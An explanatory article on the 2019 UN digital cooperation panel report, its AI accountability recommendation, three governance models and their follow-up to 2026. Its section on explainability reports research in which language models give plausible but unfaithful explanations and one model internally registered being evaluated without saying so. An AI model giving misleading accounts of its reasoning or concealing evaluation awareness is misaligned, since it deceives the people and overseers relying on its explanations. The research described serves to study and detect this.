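# "The Age of Digital Interdependence": the 2019 UN panel report, its recommendation on AI accountability, and what followed

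## The panel and its report, July 2018 to June 2019

*The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019) is a report to the Secretary-General of the United Nations, António Guterres, on how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. It was written by the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the Panel), whose 20 members Guterres appointed in July 2018. The Panel's co-chairs were the American philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, who headed the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba Group. The Panel used "digital cooperation" to mean ways of working together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology.

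Most of the report concerns internet access, human rights online, security and mechanisms for international cooperation, and only a small part concerns AI. The parts most relevant to AI accountability are Recommendation 3C, which says that AI systems' decisions should be explainable and that humans should be accountable for their use, and a set of three models for governing digital technology across borders. Guterres based his June 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation on the report, according to *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, an overview by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch.

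### The mandate

On 12 July 2018, Guterres said he was appointing the Panel because digital technology was changing the world at unprecedented scale and speed and international cooperation was inadequate to deal with it, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018). UN News reported in *UN chief pushes for greater benefits from new technology* that his team had by then spent about a year consulting industry, civil society and more than 120 member states. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador and co-head of the Panel's secretariat, told UN News that Guterres wanted to avoid the "competitive" approach that marked international discussions of trade, data and security.

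The terms of reference gave the Panel nine months to identify gaps in existing cooperation and make recommendations that others could act on. They also required it to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect the UN's structures and the prerogatives of states, industry and the technical community. These limits made the Panel unlikely to propose a new agency with powers of its own, and it did not propose one. The members met in New York in September 2018, Geneva in January 2019 and Helsinki in April, and delivered the report about nine months after the first meeting.

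### Members, money and corporate influence

Four members were serving ministers when Guterres chose them, including Nikolai Astrup of Norway. At least six worked for companies or ran their own, including Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer and vice president of Google; Kira Radinsky, director of data science at eBay; and Ma. The academics included the roboticist Edson Prestes, of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, and the French economist Jean Tirole. Nanjira Sambuli of the World Wide Web Foundation was one of the few members from civil society. Gill ran the secretariat with Jovan Kurbalija of Serbia. He was also chairing a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, a subject on which the Panel would take a position.

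Donors paid for the work, on a budget that Gill called "modest". The Panel thanked eight governments (China, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Norway, Qatar, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates), four foundations, and the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN-convened forum on internet policy. Norway, Switzerland and the Emirates each had a serving or former minister on the Panel. No technology company is on the donor list, though the Panel thanked Alibaba Group, along with dozens of other partners, for help with its consultations.

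The Panel's membership drew objections before its first meeting. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, joined Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International in calling the Panel "weighted towards business" in their *Open letter on the establishment of the UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel*. They wrote that several members came from multinationals with vested interests in how the digital sphere would be run, and that too many members came from the global North. But the four groups saw an advantage in the Panel's independence from governments, since delegates of member states would have had to defend their governments' positions. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, objected that the selection of members lacked transparency.

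The UN answered that all members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their institutions. In the Roadmap, Guterres added that they were an ["unprecedented mix of disciplines and sectors"]. A columnist for APC wrote that experts who talk as individuals can bring fresh thinking to stale debates, but still worried that the chairs came from the corporate and philanthropic sides of "Big IT" and that the members were largely digital insiders.

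The Panel's members served in a personal capacity, but page 16 of the report uses examples linked to Alibaba, which one of the Panel's co-chairs ran. The passage does not mention this connection. It presents Alipay, a payment service with ties to Alibaba, alongside Kenya's M-Pesa as a well-known case of mobile money, and credits it with millions of loans to small online merchants. It also describes Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, where an estimated 10 million small and medium-sized firms sold goods and nearly half of the entrepreneurs were women. The endnotes cite a business book on Alibaba's success for the loans and a report on an Alipay web address for the figures on sellers.

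The Panel made no recommendation specific to Alibaba based on these examples. In the same chapter, it discussed the market power of large platforms and the ability of technology firms to serve millions of people in a country without paying tax there. The passage is therefore evidence that the Panel handled a conflict of interest carelessly, but much weaker evidence that the conflict shaped its advice. More than 170 civil society groups later protested about a different issue, plans for a global digital governance body that they expected large technology companies to dominate. The Just Net Coalition announced that protest in *Más de 170 entidades de la sociedad civil se oponen*.

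### Whom the Panel consulted

The Panel and its secretariat spent the autumn of 2018 collecting concerns and ideas, and the spring of 2019 testing draft recommendations with the people they had heard from. They counted 125 activities, including town hall meetings and visits to technology hubs. An open call brought in 167 written submissions between October and January. By the Panel's count, the exercise reached over 4,000 people from 104 states, 80 international organisations, 203 companies, 125 civil society groups, 33 technical bodies, and 188 academic institutions and think tanks.

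Those totals reveal little about who participated most, so the Panel also analysed about 1,200 core participants. Of these, 40% were women and only 3% were under 30. North America and Europe together accounted for 39%, sub-Saharan Africa for 13%, and South and Central Asia for 7%; many of the rest had a global remit. The Panel admitted that it "did not wholly avoid a skew towards male and Western voices", though it thought the figures compared well with similar exercises in the technology sector. APC had complained in its open letter that the agenda of the first meeting was secret, but at the 2019 General Assembly briefing on the finished report it thanked the Panel for its openness to outside input.

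### The diagnosis: a thousand mechanisms and six gaps

The report repeatedly uses the terms "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder". Multilateral cooperation takes place between governments, as when states negotiate a treaty. Multi-stakeholder cooperation also includes companies, civil society, academics and engineers, and much of the internet's technical coordination works this way.

The choice between them had divided internet diplomacy since the UN's World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005. APC and its co-signatories described a deadlock in which some governments wanted a new UN agency or a global cybersecurity treaty and others opposed any new mechanism. Civil society groups feared that more intergovernmental control would help authoritarian states restrict speech, but they also wanted a check on large corporations. The Panel declined to choose, reasoning that only governments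 can make laws but that they need the others to understand what a technology is doing and to develop standards for it. Nine days after the launch, Kurbalija told a European audience that the two approaches complement each other, according to Digital Watch's summary of the session, *Digital cooperation* (2019).

A shortage of institutions was not the problem. A UN mapping in 2015 had found 680 mechanisms for cooperation on digital matters, and by 2019 Digital Watch listed over a thousand. (The two counts come from different bodies, so some of the growth may lie in the counting.) The Panel thought that these mechanisms mostly handled technical matters well and struggled with the economic, social and ethical ones. It named six gaps:

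- Digital issues ranked low on many political agendas. No Secretary-General had opened the IGF in person until 2018.
- Small and developing countries, women, indigenous communities, young and old people, and people with disabilities often had no effective part in technical and standard-setting bodies.
- The mechanisms overlapped, and newcomers with small budgets could find no simple way in.
- Separate institutions handled different sides of one issue. One body might treat data as a matter of standards, another as trade, and a third as human rights.
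- Policymakers lacked reliable evidence. Estimates of the value of the AI market in 2025 ran from $60 billion to $17 trillion.
- Governments, companies and civil society did not trust one another enough to work together.

The Internet Society broadly agreed with the list but preferred strengthening existing bodies to creating new ones. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, saw a contradiction in the Panel complaining of too many commissions and no easy point of entry, then mainly proposing more groups. This objection is stronger on the problem of overlap, which extra bodies could make worse, than on the gaps in evidence and participation, which required work that existing bodies were not doing.

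### Eleven recommendations

The Panel sorted its eleven recommendations into five groups. The two in bold bear most directly on the governance of AI.

- *An inclusive digital economy and society.* 1A: affordable access for every adult by 2030 to digital networks and to digital financial and health services. 1B: a platform for sharing "digital public goods", meaning freely available software, data and content. 1C: policies for the full digital inclusion of women and marginalised groups. 1D: common measures of digital inclusion.
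- *Human and institutional capacity.* 2: regional and global "help desks" to advise governments, companies and civil society on digital issues.
- *Human rights and human agency.* 3A: a UN-wide review of how human rights law applies to new technologies. 3B: cooperation by social media companies with governments and rights experts on actual or possible violations. **3C: explanation, human accountability, audits and a bar on life-and-death decisions by machines.**
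- *Trust, security and stability.* 4: a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security.
- *Global digital cooperation.* **5A: a consultation, led by the Secretary-General, on new mechanisms for digital cooperation, with the three models as its starting point.** 5B: a flexible, multi-stakeholder approach to cooperation and regulation.

The Panel suggested the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020 as the deadline for 5A's "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation", and noted that Guterres might appoint a technology envoy as part of the process. The Panel did not estimate the cost of any of this. When a listener asked about costs, Kurbalija replied that the members had discussed funding but had not made it a specific part of their recommendations.

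### What force the report has

The report is not binding. Under its terms of reference, it was an independent contribution to public debate and an aid to member states in their own consultations. The UN Digital Library's record reflects this status, listing the report under "Other Documents and Publications" with no UN document symbol, whereas the Roadmap has one (A/74/821).

The members endorsed the report as a whole "in the spirit of promoting digital cooperation", but stated that they were not unanimous on every recommendation. They recorded differences over digital identity systems and the three models without publishing a vote or naming dissenters, so readers cannot tell whether all 20 members supported recommendation 3C.

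The Panel's preferred tools were also non-binding: values and principles, standards, and certification processes, which it called soft governance. It wrote that these "should not wait for agreement on binding solutions". One reason was speed, since the World Trade Organization had last brokered an agreement on e-commerce in 1998 and technology had changed since then. Another was that companies, engineers and users can help write standards, while only states can pass laws. The Panel also wanted governments to try new regulation on a small scale before applying it widely.

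Critics doubted that soft rules would restrain anyone. The Internet Governance Project replied that states would not ask permission before regulating the internet, and would not confine themselves to small trials because of the UN. The APC columnist saw value in international declarations but observed that many governments sign them and then act otherwise. This is the approach's main weakness for AI accountability, because a developer can ignore a voluntary standard for explanation or audit unless a regulator, a court or a large customer insists on it, and the Panel could only ask them to insist.

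### Launch and first reactions

Gates and Ma presented the report to Guterres on 10 June 2019. Astrup, Cerf and Sambuli were due to present it to member states that afternoon, according to the programme for the United Nations' *Briefing on the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019). Guterres told the General Assembly that the systems for governing digital technology were "old, fragmented and reactive", according to UN News's *UN makes 'declaration of digital interdependence', with release of tech report*. He also said he would draw up a roadmap for the UN's own role, Lieberman (2019) reported in *Closing the digital divide is 'urgent' global issue, UN task force warns*. AI was a small part of the day's message, but the launch release, the United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations*, called it a "critical issue" and summarised recommendation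 3C.

The European Union welcomed the report at the Assembly briefing, as its diplomatic service recorded in *International cooperation and norms crucial for fair and safe digital future* (EEAS, 2019). The International Chamber of Commerce, speaking for business in the ICC BASIS response, liked the report's emphasis on multi-stakeholder work. Commentators were less hopeful. World Politics Review expected the findings to "fall on deaf ears" in a world increasingly divided over digital questions, and the Internet Governance Project thought the report would probably have no impact on internet governance.

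Later in 2019 the follow-up team for the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation wrote to over 400 organisations and received written replies from more than 80. It judged the reception "generally positive", with the most enthusiasm for wider internet access. Larger countries resisted Recommendations 4, 5A and 5B. The team found that many smaller states wanted the governance proposals carried out but were unwilling to oppose a major power to get them.

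## What the report said about accountability for AI

Recommendation 3C, which covers explanation, human accountability, audits and life-and-death decisions, is four sentences long. Most of the reasoning behind it is on one page of the report's third chapter.

### The clauses of Recommendation 3C

The clause on explanation concerns design, so developers would have to plan for explanations while building a system instead of adding them after a complaint. The Panel did not specify who should receive an explanation or how detailed it should be, although an engineer looking for a fault needs different information from a customer a company has turned down.

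The Panel also wanted humans to be "accountable for their use". Chapter 3 covers the people who build AI systems and choose their training data as well as the organisations that operate them, although the word "use" on its own suggests only the operators. In its commentary on 3C, the Panel wrote that humans should be "held to account", which implies consequences as well as a duty to answer questions.

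The Panel wanted audits and certification schemes to check AI systems against "engineering and ethical standards", which governments, companies and others would write together. Elsewhere in the report, it listed external audits among the ideas it had received for building trust in technology companies, and suggested that third-party audits could help firms adopt shared values. It did not ask for a legal duty to undergo an audit in any of these passages.

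The statement that machines should not make life-and-death decisions reflects the debate over weapons. In chapter 3, the Panel supported Guterres's call for a ban on machines that can take lives without human involvement. However, 3C does not mention weapons, and its wording could also apply to hospital software that ranks patients for intensive care or to a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Few people would object to automatic brakes, which are useful because they act faster than a driver. The clause therefore needs an explanation of what "delegating" a decision means, which the Panel did not provide.

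The last sentence calls for cooperation on applying principles "such as transparency and non-bias" in different social settings. According to Chapter 3, algorithms can reflect the biases of their creators, and gaps in training data can automate existing discrimination. The Panel saw this as one reason for technology companies to hire more diverse staff.

Neither chapter 3 nor the recommendations define "autonomous intelligent systems", the phrase that opens 3C. The clause on audits refers instead to "AI systems", and the Panel didn't explain whether it meant something broader. A program that only advises a bank employee on loans is arguably an AI system but not an autonomous one. On that reading, 3C would call for audits of the program but not for designing it so that its advice could be explained.

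### Who answers for a refused home loan

The Panel's argument for human accountability starts from the legal assumption that people can trace a decision back to a person. AI systems make this harder, and the Panel, citing a 2018 paper by the ethicist Wendell Wallach, feared that humans could evade responsibility for technology they had "designed, trained, adapted or deployed". It wrote that, depending on the case, liability might rest with the people who developed a system, those who chose its training data, those who decided to deploy it, or some combination of them.

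Home loans were one of the Panel's examples of decisions in which AI could discriminate too subtly for people to notice. It did not work through a case, but a hypothetical one shows the difficulty. Suppose that a bank uses an AI system to assess mortgage applications, and the system rejects a self-employed woman who has always paid her debts. All three parties may have contributed:

- The software company that developed the system programmed it to treat a month without income as a warning sign.
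- A data supplier chose past loans made almost entirely to salaried employees, so the system learned little about people with irregular incomes.
- The bank deployed the system for mortgages although the software company had tested it only on small loans, and set the score below which it would refuse an applicant.

If a bank used an AI system to decide on mortgages and it made a bad decision, the software company could blame the data, the data supplier could say it didn't know the data would be used for mortgages, and the bank could say it had relied on experts. The Panel worried about this kind of evasion.

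With an explanation, the applicant would learn that her irregular income had counted against her. She could then correct a mistake in her file or argue that the factor was irrelevant. But she might still not know whether the fault lay in the software, the data or the bank's cut-off score.

An auditor could compare thousands of decisions and find that the system rejected self-employed people far more often than their repayment records justified, a pattern no single applicant could see. The auditor could also help divide responsibility among the three parties, given access to the design documents, the training data and the bank's settings. The audit would not by itself reopen the woman's application.

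An appeal could change the outcome for a loan applicant if the person hearing it had the authority to grant the loan. In chapter 3, the Panel wrote that people should have a "meaningful opportunity to appeal" and that organisations should use AI with "extreme caution" in decisions about people's opportunities or rights. Neither point appears in Recommendation 3C or the commentary on it. A government or company that followed only the numbered recommendations would therefore miss the appeal, the one safeguard that could change the decision.

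The omission also matters for a practice that the Panel welcomed earlier in the report. The chapter on economic inclusion described lenders who use phone location data and online payment history to assess people without collateral. These methods can make credit available to people whom banks have ignored, but applicants will struggle to guess which parts of their data led to a refusal.

### "We believe", not "we recommend"

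The Panel began 3C with "we believe" and five other recommendations (1A, 1B, 2, 4 and 5A) with "we recommend". This is weak evidence that members had doubts about 3C, because the Panel also began 1D with "we believe", then called for urgent agreement on measures of digital inclusion and listed the institutions that should publish them.

A more serious weakness is that the Panel gave nobody a task or a deadline in 3C. It addressed 3A to the Secretary-General and 3B to social media companies, and it set target years in 1A and 5A. In 3C it called only for cooperation "with multiple stakeholders", so nobody can say that a particular government, company or UN agency failed to carry it out.

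Recommendation 3C does not mention the three possible liable parties either, and the Panel did not rank them in chapter 3. The Panel had reason for restraint, since liability law varies between countries and the facts vary between cases. But it could have proposed that any one of the parties compensate the injured person in full and then recover a share from the others. Many legal systems already do this when several parties cause one harm, and the applicant would not have had to work out which of three organisations was at fault.

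### What 3C took from earlier principles

The Panel presented its position as support for an "emerging global consensus", and much of 3C did repeat existing texts. In early 2020, during UN discussions on how to follow up 3C, Daniel Stauffacher of the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace pointed to analyses of more than 80 sets of AI principles. The foundation had wanted more from the Panel. It had proposed a UN-level body for technology and AI, and had asked what the UN could do to oversee algorithms on ethical grounds.

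Three texts are especially close to Recommendation 3C. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The group asked for explanations suited to the recipient's knowledge, independent audits of systems that affect fundamental rights, and accessible redress. It also accepted that nobody can fully explain some "black box" systems, a problem the Panel did not address, and suggested compensating with other measures such as better records and audits.

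The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, less than three weeks before the Panel published its report. Under these principles, people harmed by an AI system should receive enough information to challenge the result. Those who develop or operate AI are accountable according to their roles and "the state of art". The principles do not call for audits or certification.

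The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, ran an initiative on the ethics of "autonomous and intelligent systems". The second version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017) called for lawmakers and courts to clarify who is responsible for such systems, and for records that would make it possible to identify the responsible party. In 2018 the IEEE started a programme to develop certification for transparency, accountability and reduced bias.

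The report's endnotes give some evidence of influence. The Panel cited the IEEE document when discussing biased AI, and the European guidelines among its sources on values, but none of the 214 endnotes cites the OECD's principles. The IEEE's terminology and certification programme resemble the wording of 3C, but this does not prove that the Panel's drafters borrowed from the IEEE.

The life-and-death clause is easier to trace. The Panel cited two statements by Guterres against autonomous weapons and the 2018 report of the UN expert group on such weapons. Gill had chaired that group, which had already suggested the principle that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines. The *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI* (2018), another of the Panel's sources, also reserves the decision to kill for human beings.

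Little in 3C was therefore new. But it combined civilian accountability with a position on life-and-death decisions in a report addressed to all UN members, most of which belonged to neither the EU nor the OECD. An important weakness compared with the European and OECD texts was that it gave people no way to contest a decision.

### Can AI systems explain their decisions?

A bank that scores applicants with a simple formula can see how much each factor counted. It cannot do this with a large language model, which produces its answers through calculations on billions of numbers. Users usually ask the model for its reasons instead. Researchers call the reply "faithful" if it matches the process that led to the decision, and "plausible" if it sounds convincing. The first clause of 3C depends on this distinction, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation could mislead an applicant, a bank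 and a court.

Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results for different tasks and models. For this reason, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt models' explanations in general: models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, and asking for an explanation may change the decision.

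One common way to test whether a model's explanations are faithful is to change a single detail in the input. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The researchers then add that he did so "secretly". If the model's judgement changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. An auditor could test a loan system in the same way by changing only the applicant's type of employment.

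Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a broader test on 18 models. They gave each model a case, such as a medical or employment record, and collected its answer and explanation. Other AI models then predicted how it would answer a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

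(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, it gains 4 of the 20 percentage points left to gain, a score of 20%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, helped less than a model's own. This is some evidence that models have at least partial access to their own workings.

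However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve. In a test on predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations became more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did, so the results did not suggest that models were mainly hiding social bias.

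Smaller models have produced less encouraging results. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose among possible answers to quiz questions and to name a fact missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact, or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and asked again. In one group of three models, the missing fact was more likely than the irrelevant sentence to make a model switch to the rejected answer. The effect was not statistically significant in three other models, or when the first three had more answers to choose from. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

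Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its account of itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activity. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented that it was being evaluated, but its output did not mention this.

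These methods are still far from fully explaining a model's decisions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, used to aim to understand them fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also wrote that better tools for monitoring models' internal activity are increasingly urgent, because written reasoning may become a less complete guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

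The clause on explanation is still useful, because a principle can guide design before anyone knows how to satisfy it fully. A bank that took 3C seriously could choose a simple scoring formula over a language model, keep records of each decision, or leave mortgage decisions to its staff. The Panel itself argued that shared values are most useful where the law has limited reach, such as when a technology is still new. Companies may, however, treat any fluent explanation as compliance. To prevent this, a regulator or customer would have to ask for evidence that explanations are faithful, such as the results of the tests above, and refuse to rely on AI for important decisions where that evidence is poor.

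### Audits and certification in practice

Audits have moved further from principle into law. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, nine years after the Panel's report. The law makes audits compulsory, which 3C did not propose. But it covers only these developers, so it would not apply to a bank that uses AI to assess mortgages.

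Independent bodies can also certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibilities, but it does not set a minimum level of accuracy, fairness or explanation for a particular system. A bank could therefore be certified even if its software rejected self-employed applicants without good reason.

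## The three models of digital cooperation and what became of them

In Recommendation 3C, the Panel called for audits of AI systems against shared standards, but it didn't decide where governments, companies and others would write those standards. Its three models of digital cooperation were ideas for where they could do this. An international standard for auditing AI systems illustrates how the models differ. It would cover what auditors test, which records developers must give them and what counts as a failure. A regulator might want such a standard because auditors in different countries examine mortgage software in ways that can't be compared.

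### Internet Governance Forum Plus

The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation saw two main weaknesses in the IGF. Its discussions seldom led to action, and too few governments and businesses took part, especially from small and developing countries. "IGF Plus" would keep the annual meeting and have five parts:

- An *Advisory Group*, based on the IGF's existing one, would prepare the meeting and choose a few issues to focus on each year.
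- A *Cooperation Accelerator* would connect institutions working on the same issue and help new coalitions to form.
- A *Policy Incubator* would look into reported gaps in regulation and, where existing rules did not fill them, assemble a group to draft proposals.
- An *Observatory and Help Desk* would follow trends in digital policy and direct requests for advice to organisations that could answer them.
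- A *trust fund* would collect contributions from governments, companies and others.

The regulator in the example could ask the Policy Incubator to look into AI audits, and the Advisory Group could make them a focus of the next annual meeting. The Cooperation Accelerator would bring in the standards bodies and consumer groups already studying the subject. If no existing standard was good enough, volunteers from the interested organisations would draft one and propose it to governments and standards bodies, which would decide whether to adopt it. A regulator could enforce the standard only if national law gave it that power.

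### Distributed Co-Governance Architecture

The second model is based on how engineers run much of the internet. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, volunteers write technical standards that companies adopt because they want their equipment to work together. The Panel proposed extending this approach to economic and social questions.

Anyone concerned with an issue could form a "digital cooperation network" to work on it for a limited time. Permanent "network support platforms" would provide these networks with facilities and help them find participants. A "network of networks" would loosely coordinate all this through an annual forum, shared research and a "norm exchange", which would connect people who write norms with people who might use them.

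The model separates designing norms from enforcing them. Lenders, software developers, auditors and consumer groups could form a network, perhaps hosted by the IEEE, and publish an audit standard with a plan for implementing it. A bank could adopt the standard immediately, and a government could later copy it into law. That government's regulators and courts would then handle breaches and disputes.

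This could be quick, but the companies that sell AI systems would have the most money and the strongest motive to take part, so they could end up writing the tests for their own products. The Panel knew that technical communities tend to be "relatively homogenous" and asked for special efforts to include developing countries and marginalised groups. But it also wanted the support platforms to stay out of decisions about who belonged to a network, so nobody would have the authority to correct an unbalanced one.

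### Digital Commons Architecture

International treaties treat parts of the sea and outer space as "commons", which states must look after together. The Panel thought some digital resources, such as the internet's common protocols, needed similar care. It proposed dividing the work into tracks, each led by a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multi-stakeholder forum. An annual meeting would discuss the tracks' reports, and a small UN secretariat would provide light coordination. Voluntary contributions, and possibly membership fees for companies, would pay for it.

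The Panel suggested a global certification process for the values and ethics of new technology among its early topics, which is close to the audit example. A lead organisation such as UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, could set up a working group to try different audit methods on real lending systems. Participants would turn the lessons into guidance at the annual meeting and later report on how they had used it. Governments could take the guidance to another forum and negotiate binding rules there. This model would take longer to produce a standard, but the standard would have been tested before anyone recommended it.

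### No power to bind anyone

None of the models could have forced a company to accept an audit. A company that failed one would face consequences only if a law, a regulator or a customer's contract imposed them. The Panel deliberately left out enforcement powers because it preferred soft governance and its terms of reference protected the prerogatives of states and industry.

All three models were also multi-stakeholder. They included trust funds to help poorer participants, were meant to bring overlapping discussions together, and limited the UN to convening and light coordination. The Panel did not choose between them. Its members disagreed about how the models should work, and some thought strengthening existing agencies would solve many of the problems. The Panel suggested that others could combine elements of all three and, in Recommendation 5A, asked Guterres to consult on them.

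### The consultation of 2019 and 2020

The IGF began collecting views in July 2019. In its call for comments, *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (IGF, 2019), it asked whether the proposals went beyond the forum's mandate and whether voluntary donations could pay for them. The forum's trust fund had historically not covered even its basic budget. Respondents included the governments of Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, as well as Microsoft and the Internet Society.

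EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, ran its own consultation. *Main conclusions of EuroDIG's stakeholder consultation* (Carvell, 2019) reports that respondents favoured IGF Plus and that none expressed support for the other two models. Some thought these would duplicate structures that already worked, and some rejected the comparison with the sea and outer space. Respondents asked who would pay for the new parts of IGF Plus, and many were sceptical about help desks because several organisations already ran them. They also wanted to give existing AI initiatives more time before anyone made detailed proposals on auditing and certification, so a shared audit standard would have met resistance even from supporters of IGF Plus.

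The follow-up team for the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation also found that IGF Plus had the most support, though some respondents liked the Digital Commons Architecture. One concern was that a forum meant to be both multi-stakeholder and multilateral might do neither well. The IGF's *Consultation on the follow-up on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel* (2020) reports that most participants at a meeting in Geneva in January 2020 wanted to improve existing arrangements. Some suggested borrowing the best ideas from the other models.

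People who already valued the IGF were likely to be overrepresented, which weakens this preference as evidence. The IGF had requested comments specifically on IGF Plus, and the Geneva meeting was part of its own planning session.

The UN organised further talks through eight roundtables. Germany, the United Arab Emirates and the office of Fabrizio Hochschild, the UN official coordinating the follow-up, led the work on Recommendations 5A and 5B. They consulted people in over 100 countries, mostly online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and received more than 30 written contributions. In a July 2020 draft of their options paper, the Governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, in *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020), reported that IGF Plus had "by far the most support". They proposed several changes to the Panel's design:

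- They supported the Cooperation Accelerator but doubted the need for a Policy Incubator. They preferred to strengthen the IGF's "dynamic coalitions" and "best practice forums", groups that already worked on particular topics between annual meetings.
- They wanted the help desk to pass on requests without duplicating the work of organisations that gave advice.
- They added a small, high-level leadership group, which was not part of the Panel's model.
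- They suggested professional fundraising, larger contributions from big companies and a membership fee with exemptions for poorer participants.

Germany and the Emirates submitted the options paper on 3 September 2020, according to EuroDIG (2020), but Guterres had already published the Roadmap in June. In the Roadmap he proposed strengthening the IGF, including through a "strategic and empowered multistakeholder high-level body", but he did not formally adopt any of the models. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Grasping the opportunities of digital technology* (2020) described the Roadmap as summing up the main content of the options paper, so the consultation probably influenced Guterres before the paper was finished.

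### Fears of government and corporate control

Some respondents in the follow-up to the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation feared that international governance would damage the internet's free-market character. Others feared that international standards for online content would help states that wanted more censorship. Supporters of IGF Plus could reply that the forum would remain a place for discussion. According to the Governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, nobody they consulted wanted it to negotiate treaties. That answers the fear of direct control, but a government could still cite a non-binding norm to justify a restrictive law at home.

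Fears of corporate control centred on the high-level body proposed in the Roadmap, which more than 170 civil society groups protested against. To address such fears, the options paper proposed including all stakeholder groups, guarding against "undue influence" by donors and publishing how the secretariat raised and spent money. But its plan also depended on larger contributions from big companies, and publishing donations does not remove the donors' influence.

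Guterres created the body in 2022 as the IGF Leadership Panel. Digital Watch noted in its summary of an *IGF Leadership Panel Event* that the panel originated in the Roadmap. Its chair is Vint Cerf, the Google vice president who had served on the 2019 Panel, and its vice-chair is the journalist Maria Ressa. The Leadership Panel gives strategic advice and promotes the IGF, but it cannot make rules. Corporate control in the strict sense is therefore unlikely, although the panel's members may influence which issues get attention.

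### The IGF becomes permanent

After the World Summit on the Information Society, the Secretary-General established the IGF with a temporary mandate, which the General Assembly renewed in 2010 and 2015. The latest mandate ended in 2025, when the Assembly held its 20-year review of the summit. On 17 December 2025, member states made the IGF a permanent UN forum in the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*.

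The old disagreement about governments' role returned during the negotiations. According to CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy, some states wanted a separate governmental segment at the IGF, while others thought it would weaken the forum's multi-stakeholder character (*UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*). Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, reported that developing countries in the Group of 77 worried that governments and companies in the global North increasingly shaped decisions affecting them. The compromise was a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders".

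The Panel's report had only a limited part in these changes. The IGF's mandate was due for review in 2025 anyway, and permanence was not one of the proposals in IGF Plus. The Leadership Panel has a clearer connection to the report, through the consultation and the Roadmap. Most of the new bodies in IGF Plus do not exist:

| Proposed part of IGF Plus | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advisory Group | Exists, but is older than the report. Guterres appointed 40 members for 2025. |
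| Cooperation Accelerator | No separate body. Dynamic coalitions and the IGF secretariat do some of this work. |
| Policy Incubator | No separate body. Best practice forums and policy networks discuss possible policies. |
| Observatory and Help Desk | No separate body. The secretariat publishes documents and offers training. |
| Trust fund | The IGF still relies on voluntary contributions, as it did before the report. |
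| Secretariat linked to the Secretary-General's office | Not adopted. The secretariat remains in the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA). |

The IGF has nevertheless grown. The Panel counted 114 national, regional and youth forums linked to it in 2019, and the General Assembly counted more than 170 in 2025. The IGF (2026) reported that over 9,000 people took part in its 2025 meeting in Norway.

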